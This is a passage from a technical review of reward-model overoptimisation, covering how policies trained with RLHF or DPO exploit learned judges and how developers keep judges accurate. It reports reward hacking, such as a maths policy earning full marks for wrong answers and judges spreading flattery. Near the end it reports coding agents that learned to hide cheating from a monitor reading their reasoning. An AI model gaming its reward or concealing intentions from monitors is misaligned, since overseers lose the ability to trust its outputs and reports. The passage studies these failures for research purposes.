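where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each judge (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO). The first term is the early improvement and the second is the growing damage. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For choosing the best of $n$ answers without training the policy, the formula is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$.

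Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ but almost the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. Larger policies started out better, but a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, judges of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data, because random errors in the judge's scores can't explain it. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. On average, true quality still rises by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the judge,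 and they warn that the formula may fail for models that are.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the result to training without a separate judge. They trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, and used GPT-4 to compare summaries. Quality again rose and then fell. When the policy had more freedom to move from its starting point, it was often at its best after only a quarter of the training data. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm isn't essential. The smallest policy was affected most, possibly because with DPO a smaller policy is also a weaker implicit judge.

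Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

A set of $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. If the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best of them is expected to be about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Nobody has compared any answer better than that one, and the labels give no way to find it.

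If the gain is exactly proportional to this expression, going from 5,600 labels to 56,000 raises it by only about 13%. The tenfold increase also makes another 2.3 nats of movement worthwhile, because $\log 10$ is about 2.3. The rule fitted well in experiments with judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, although plain $\log M$ did nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. Their theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their quality. It therefore describes a fixed judge. A judge updated with labels on a better policy's answers may escape the limit.

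Raychev and colleagues' experiments are closer to the design discussed here because they use fixed judges to label fresh pairs for DPO. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. The gold labeller was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes. In one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating according to the gold labeller peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time.

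A judge's accuracy before policy training was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings. Those policies also fell less after their peaks, by an average of 60 Elo points compared with 130. The gold labeller was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges, and a small check with a different model was inconclusive. Their advantage is therefore uncertain, but high accuracy on a fixed set of stories doesn't guarantee good labels as the policy changes.

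Decline is common under long or strong optimisation, but when it starts varies widely, and some runs end before it does. This evidence does not establish the stronger claim by Wang and colleagues that an eventual decline is structurally guaranteed when the judge is flawed.

### What a KL penalty does and what it costs

The penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model is usually a charge for KL divergence. Reinforcement learning then maximises

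$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In DPO, $\beta$ plays the same role. The penalty limits drift, but it doesn't make the judge any more accurate.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the policy settle closer to where it started, but it didn't change the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

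The penalty's main drawback is that it depends on how unusual a change is, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the reference model uses a clearer layout in 1% of its answers and flatters the user in 50%, and the judge adds 0.3 to the score for either. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of each by $e^{3}$, or about 20, so it uses the clearer layout in only 17% of its answers but flatters the user in 95%. A penalty strong enough to prevent the increase in flattery would also keep the policy from using the clearer layout in more than a few answers.

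A strong penalty can therefore greatly limit the policy's quality. When Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$ in DPO, the policy's peak rating from the gold labeller was 357 with $\beta=0.1$ and 1,122 with $\beta=0.002$, the weakest penalty they tried. These runs lasted about 260 steps, so the weak penalty might have done worse in longer runs. In a single run by Ackermann and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarise Reddit posts had a win rate of 59.6% with the usual penalty. Measuring the penalty from a more recent version of the policy raised this to 67.5% with the same judge. The original reference had apparently limited the policy's improvement while the judge's scores were still useful.

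A KL penalty can also fail to prevent exploitation if the judge makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose 1 in $10^{18}$ of the reference model's answers gets a score a million points too high. A policy that writes such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 1,000 points, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.03 nats. The other 99.9% of its answers are no better than before.

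*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the judge's score can rise without limit while true quality stays at the reference model's level. This can happen when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls too slowly as its size grows. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, against which the penalty protects better. But a modest preference for longer answers is enough to cause ordinary overoptimisation, even without extreme errors.

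## How can the judge be kept accurate?

Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judge learned from, so even a good judge needs updating. Developers can pay people to label the policy's current answers. They can also change how much each old label counts, or retrain the judge on labels made without people.

| Remedy | What it assumes | New human labels | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
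| Label the current answers | People can tell which answer is better | 1,000 per round in the experiment below | Retraining the judge each round, and often the policy too |
| Reweight the old labels | The old answers include some like the current ones | None | About 19% in one experiment |
| Retrain the judge without people | Some cheap signal picks out the better answer | None | Varies widely |

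### Collecting labels in rounds

The judge in *D2PO* gets a few new labels at a time while the policy keeps training. Iterated RLHF, the version companies have widely adopted, works in a few large rounds. In each round, people label pairs from the latest policy, the developer trains a judge on the labels, and the policy trains on that judge's scores until the next round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to find out which details matter. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their judges had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of people. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was tiny, so little kept the policy from exploiting the judge.

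In the first round, the labeller's score for the policy's answers collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance if the policy restarted from the original model each round.

The researchers tried three ways of using labels from several rounds. Training the judge on only the latest 1,000 labels worked much better than training it on the 1,000 from the first round, so labels on a trained policy's answers were more useful than the same number on the starting policy's. Training on 1,000 labels sampled from all the rounds worked slightly better still. Training on all the labels worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Since the mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels, the advantage of using all the labels probably comes mostly from having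 more of them.

Pooling adds no labeling cost, because the developer has already paid for the old labels. Training the judge takes longer with every round, but it is usually a small part of the total training time. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, described below, training the judge took 42 minutes and training the policy took 507. *D2PO* trains the judge only on each round's new gold labels, so mixing in the old ones looks like an easy improvement to try.

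The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the policy continued from its latest weights, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average score at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers were so similar that a better judge had few differences to compare. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but didn't match restarting from the original model within four rounds.

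This is a warning for any loop that, like *D2PO*, never restarts the policy. But 6,000 steps without a correction to the judge are enough for a policy to go badly wrong. *D2PO* updates its judge after every 32 to 1,280 pairs, which gives its policy much less time to exploit any one version, so it may not need restarts.

Combining the judges from different rounds was less useful than pooling their labels. With the smaller judges, averaging their scores or their weights was no better than using the latest judge alone. With the larger judges, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the labels.

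The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers did. Average scores also made the judge look more accurate than it was. Even as the judge's average came closer to the labeller's, the distributions of their scores still diverged when the policy had changed a lot. Wolf and colleagues examined the whole distribution because errors among the highest scores affect the policy most.

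With a big model, training the policy four times and keeping only the last version could cost more than the 4,000 labels.

### What laboratories report

Laboratories were already labelling in rounds in 2022. OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes sampling answers from the best current policy, having people label them and training a new judge on the results. Anthropic's 2022 report on training a helpful and harmless assistant gives a more specific reason for repeating the process. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's judges were poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, and the Anthropic team attributed this to a lack of such answers in the training data. Anthropic also restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in each round, as recommended in the later experiment.

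Meta's Llama 2 report (2023) is a standard example of continual human labelling. Tianyuan Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, cite it for collecting human preferences on recently generated answers and updating the reward model with them, but object that this takes too much human labour to scale. (This is not the Shi whose theory of label counts appeared earlier.) Llama 3 (2024) also went through several rounds of sampling, fine-tuning and DPO.

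Accounts from 2026 describe the same cycle with more ways to keep the judge accurate. Wang and colleagues write that developers repeatedly retrain reward models, strengthen model judges and add adversarial examples, then optimise the policy again.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and WeChat, describes a production model that answers questions in WeChat's search engine and handles tens of millions of requests a day. Its developers periodically refresh a set of ranked answers and use it to correct the judge as their aims change. These rankings serve the same purpose as new human labels in the older pipelines, though they needn't come from people.

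### Reweighting the old labels

Old labels don't become wrong when the policy changes. Someone who preferred a polite email to a rude one presumably still does, but the policy may now write mostly polite emails, so the judge needs to be good at comparing polite emails with each other. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the judge on the existing labels, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to write.

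The weights follow from a short calculation. Let $z=(x,y_w,y_l)$ be a labelled pair and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the judge's loss on it. The average loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$ is a sum over all possible pairs, and multiplying and dividing by each pair's probability under the first policy $\pi_1$ leaves it unchanged:

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta)=\sum_z P_{\pi_i}(z)\,\ell(z;\theta)=\sum_z P_{\pi_1}(z)\,\frac{P_{\pi_i}(z)}{P_{\pi_1}(z)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

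The right-hand side is an average over the old pairs, with the fraction as each pair's weight. A labelled pair's probability is the chance of drawing the prompt, times the chance that the policy writes each of the answers, times the chance that a person prefers $y_w$. The prompt and the person don't depend on the policy, so those terms cancel, leaving

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w|x)\,\pi_i(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}.$$

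If the policy has become four times as likely to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the pair counts twice. Both models can compute these probabilities, so the method needs no new answers or labels. But it needs the model that wrote the old answers, which rules out public datasets whose answers came from unknown or unavailable models.

The old answers must also include some like the current ones. A real dataset contains only answers that someone sampled, even though a language model gives every possible text some probability. In the earlier example, every labelled answer had at most 150 words, so no set of weights on those answers could teach the judge that people dislike 300-word answers.

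Even when such answers are present, there may be too few. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the reweighted judge becomes as good on the current answers as its network allows. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, $W$, and its sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. The same guarantee can therefore take 100 times as many labels with $W=10$ as with $W=1$.

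Weights on real text can be far larger than 10. When a policy has moved 10 nats, one of its typical answers is about 22,000 times as likely as before, so a pair of them has a weight of nearly 500 million. With weights that large, a handful of pairs would determine what the judge learned.

### How much does the reweighting do?

To avoid such extreme weights, the researchers flatten them in their language-model experiments. The weight becomes

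$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and 10^0.001 is 1.0023, so no pair's weight rises by more than 0.23%. A pair that has become a million times less likely still keeps 98.6% of its weight. The judge is therefore training on almost the same data as the first time, and we can conclude little about it from the proof about the exact weights.

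The full method nonetheless did well. It trains the policy in stages, and between stages it retrains the judge with the new weights. It also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and resets the part of PPO that predicts future scores. The simulated labeller was a reward model with 8 billion parameters. These are the policies' win rates against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by that labeller:

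| Task | Policy | DPO | Usual reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers | Pythia, 1 billion | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
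| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. "Usual reinforcement learning" means PPO, except for the largest policy, which used a related method called GRPO. The improvement is large on summaries and modest on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy also rose, from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages.

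An ablation, which tested parts of the method separately, suggests that the judge's new weights contribute little to the improvement. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter policy on summaries, the two-stage method had a win rate of 68.6%. Changing only the KL reference raised PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%, which accounts for 7.9 points of the two-stage method's 9-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Resetting only PPO's internal predictions gave 60.0%.

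The three-stage method reached 71.7%, so the judge could have contributed more there. However, a 4-point gap between two single runs isn't strong evidence when repeated runs varied by about 2 to 3 points. It's also unclear whether the run with only the new reference lasted as long as two stages or three.

A second test varied the exponent $\eta$ with $\alpha$ set to 1. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If reweighting caused the gain, one would expect the win rate to depend on $\eta$, which controls how strong the reweighting is. At 0.03, a pair that is a million times less likely than another gets only 66% of its weight, yet the policy did no better than at 0.001, where the weights are nearly equal.

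ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, also moves the reference, under the name "reference resets". In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, weakening the penalty also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method. They didn't tune the penalty for their own method, so such tuning can't explain its better result.

The extra training time is small, with three stages taking 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO. But the judges trained on about 278,000 labelled pairs, which would cost some $360,000 at $1.30 each, so these experiments don't represent the situation of a developer with very few labels. The method still beat PPO on smaller datasets, but DPO beat both on the smallest ones. For someone who can afford only a few thousand labels, moving the KL reference is worth trying, but reweighting has not yet shown a clear benefit of its own.

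### When the newer answer counts as the better one

A judge can also train on new pairs that people haven't labelled. A method called RLP-SPG labels them using the policy's own consistency. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, another model groups them by meaning, and an answer from the largest group is preferred to one from a smaller group. Ackermann and colleagues built their own version, which did worse than PPO on three of four combinations of task and policy. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, so the most common answer seems to be a poor guide to the best summary.

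Mutual-Taught, the method from Shi and colleagues, relies on progress instead. Their policy is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and their judge an existing reward model of the same size. They split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts:

1. The policy answers the first part, the judge labels the answers, and the policy trains on them with DPO.
2. The policies from before and after that training both answer the second part. The newer policy's answer counts as the winner, and the judge trains on these pairs, together with some that the original judge labelled.
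3. The updated judge labels answers to the third part, and the policy trains again.

Step 2 assumes that training made the policy better. If training improved the response in 65% of pairs, the labels are 65% accurate, no worse than many of the judges in earlier sections.

The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. With a fixed judge, three rounds of DPO on all the prompts reached 47.2%. The updated judge also helped a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which reached 46.8% with the new judge and 42.0% with the original. So the judge had learned something more general than the habits of one policy. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the judge's average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

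Part of this success may come from a rule unrelated to the judge's training. To stop answers from growing ever longer, the researchers choose the shortest answer with an above-average score as the winner when they train the policy. They could add this rule because length is a well-known bias, but they couldn't write one for a bias that nobody has noticed.

### How judge and policy drift together

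Labels that always favour the newer policy reward any change in its behaviour, including any flaw it learned from the judge.

Suppose the judge slightly overrates flattery, and training on its labels has raised the policy's share of flattering answers from 10% to 30%. The judge is then retrained on pairs that each contain one answer from the old policy and one from the new, with the new answer always labelled the winner. Only the new answer flatters the user in 27% of pairs, and only the old answer does in 7%, so the flattering answer wins 79% of the pairs in which just one answer flatters. The retrained judge learns to favour flattery whether or not people do. If the next round of training raises the share to 60%, the new labels favour flattery in 78% of such pairs, and the bias persists through another update.

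The same arithmetic spreads good habits, which is presumably why the method can work. The labels themselves can't tell the two cases apart.

Mutual-Taught has two safeguards, but both depend on the judge. It drops pairs where the judge strongly prefers the older answer, and it keeps a new version of the policy only if the judge prefers its answers to the previous version's at least 60% of the time. A judge that already overrates flattery will let flattering answers through both safeguards.

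In a longer run with four smaller rounds, the judge preferred each new policy to the previous one in 63.5%, 67.3%, 65.1% and 57.7% of comparisons. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 grades, rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, before falling to 40.3%. In the last round, the judge still preferred the new policy even though it scored worse under GPT-4's grading. The 60% threshold stopped the training in time, but a 55% threshold would have let the worse policy's answers become the judge's next set of winners.

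Wang and colleagues argue that judges and policies often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens. The fall in the fourth round is a single case, and the gains in *J-Zero* lasted through ten rounds. Still, growing agreement between a judge and a policy doesn't show whether they are improving or getting worse together.

### Checking the judge against a rule

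In mathematics, a program can help check whether answers are correct. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a method that updates the judge and policy together, uses a program called Math-Verify to find the final number or expression in an answer and compare it with the known solution. In an initial test, the program was right 96% of the time when it accepted an answer, but it recognised only 63% of the correct answers because many gave the result in an unexpected format. Using it directly as the reward would therefore punish many correct solutions.

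Their judge, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads the question, the known solution and the policy's answer, and handles unusual formats better. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each problem and trains on the judge's scores. The judge then trains on a pair of answers to each problem. The winner is an answer that Math-Verify accepted. To make the loser, a language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and Math-Verify checks that the new result doesn't match the known solution. If there is no valid pair, the judge doesn't train on that problem.

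The updates matter because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge. When the judge wasn't updated, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy improved at first, but around step 120 its accuracy on a set of competition problems dropped from 58% to below 52%, while the judge's scores jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. The policy had learned to get full marks for wrong answers. By the end, its average accuracy on five tests was about 29%, down from about 55% before training. (The paper prints 38.9% for the final average, which doesn't match its five separate results.) With the updated judge, the judge's scores stayed around 0.5 and the policy's final average was 58.0%.

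A standard test would not have shown that the fixed and updated judges differed greatly in how reliable they remained on answers from the policy each was training. On a benchmark of other models' mathematical answers, the fixed judge was 89.4% accurate, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout training.

But training with the judge worked hardly better than training with only the rule that checked it. Training on Math-Verify's verdicts alone gave 57.5%, half a point less than *Cooper*. A second policy, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 42.2% with the rule and 42.7% with *Cooper*. So when a program can check the answers this well, a developer may not need a learned judge. Checking the judge against a rule isn't possible when no program can check the answers, as with the email to the professor.

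### Checking the judge against ranked answers

DynamicRubric is meant for open-ended answers of that kind. In its judge, one model reads the prompt and eight answers from the current policy, then writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A second model, which never changes, applies every criterion to every answer. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If all eight answers were polite emails to the professor, "is polite" would not separate them, but "proposes a specific new deadline" might.

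The researchers train the first model to write criteria that do separate the answers. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns

$$\bar v\,(1-\bar v),$$

which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it, about 0.11 when seven of eight do, and zero when all of them do. This measure needs no labels, so the judge can keep up with the policy as its answers become more alike. But it has no sense of direction. "Proposes a deadline" and "doesn't propose a deadline" earn exactly the same, and so does "contains a semicolon" if half the emails have one.

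The model writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's answers. The researchers then reward it if the same criteria reproduce the rankings in Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. Nectar comes from a project on learning from AI feedback, so its rankings may not match what people would choose.

With this judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.5% to 67.1%. The same policy reached 50.6% with a fixed 27-billion-parameter reward model and 58.5% with criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote without seeing the answers. These setups differ in several ways, but *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* also isolates the effect of updating the judge. After one round, the researchers trained the judge further on answers from either the original policy or the current one. Training on the current policy's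 answers produced the better judge, and the policy that then trained with it improved more on all four writing and chat tests than one that kept the older judge.

The outside rankings seem to matter less than the argument about direction would suggest. Across six tests of the judge, average accuracy was 58.1% with the full method and 56.9% without the rankings. Removing the reward for separating answers lowered accuracy more, to 52.7%. The rankings may add little because the model has already learned roughly what makes an answer good, so most of the criteria it writes favor better answers. This comparison also covered only one stretch of training with a single policy. The rankings should be most useful over many rounds, since a small error in direction could grow.

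Training the policy with DynamicRubric used 3.0 times as many GPU-hours as training it with a simple rule. Training with the fixed 27-billion-parameter reward model used 2.2 times as many. WeChat evidently found the extra computing acceptable. When it compared the new model with its previous one on real users, it saw statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, though it keeps the figures confidential. But people may also spend longer with a search engine because its answers flatter them, or because they haven't found what they wanted.

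### Keeping some human labels out of training

A check becomes less independent once training depends on it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with coding agents in which a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning detected cheating more often than a monitor that saw only their actions. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat, but the monitor no longer detected it.

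For the same reason, Nectar's rankings can't cleanly test a judge that trained on them, and gold labels can't test the *D2PO* judge after it has learned from them. A developer needs some human labels that neither the judge nor the policy trains on. Labels on the policy's current pairs show whether the judge still ranks them correctly. Comparisons between the current policy and an earlier one show whether training is still improving the answers, which Mutual-Taught assumes without checking with people.

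Such a check is fairly cheap. At $1.30 each, 200 comparisons cost $260 and give a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points. Human error makes real progress harder to detect, though. If the new answer is better in 65% of pairs and people are right 75% of the time, they will prefer it in only 57.5% of pairs, about two sampling errors above an even split. With 500 comparisons, which cost $650, the same result would be more than three sampling errors above an even split.
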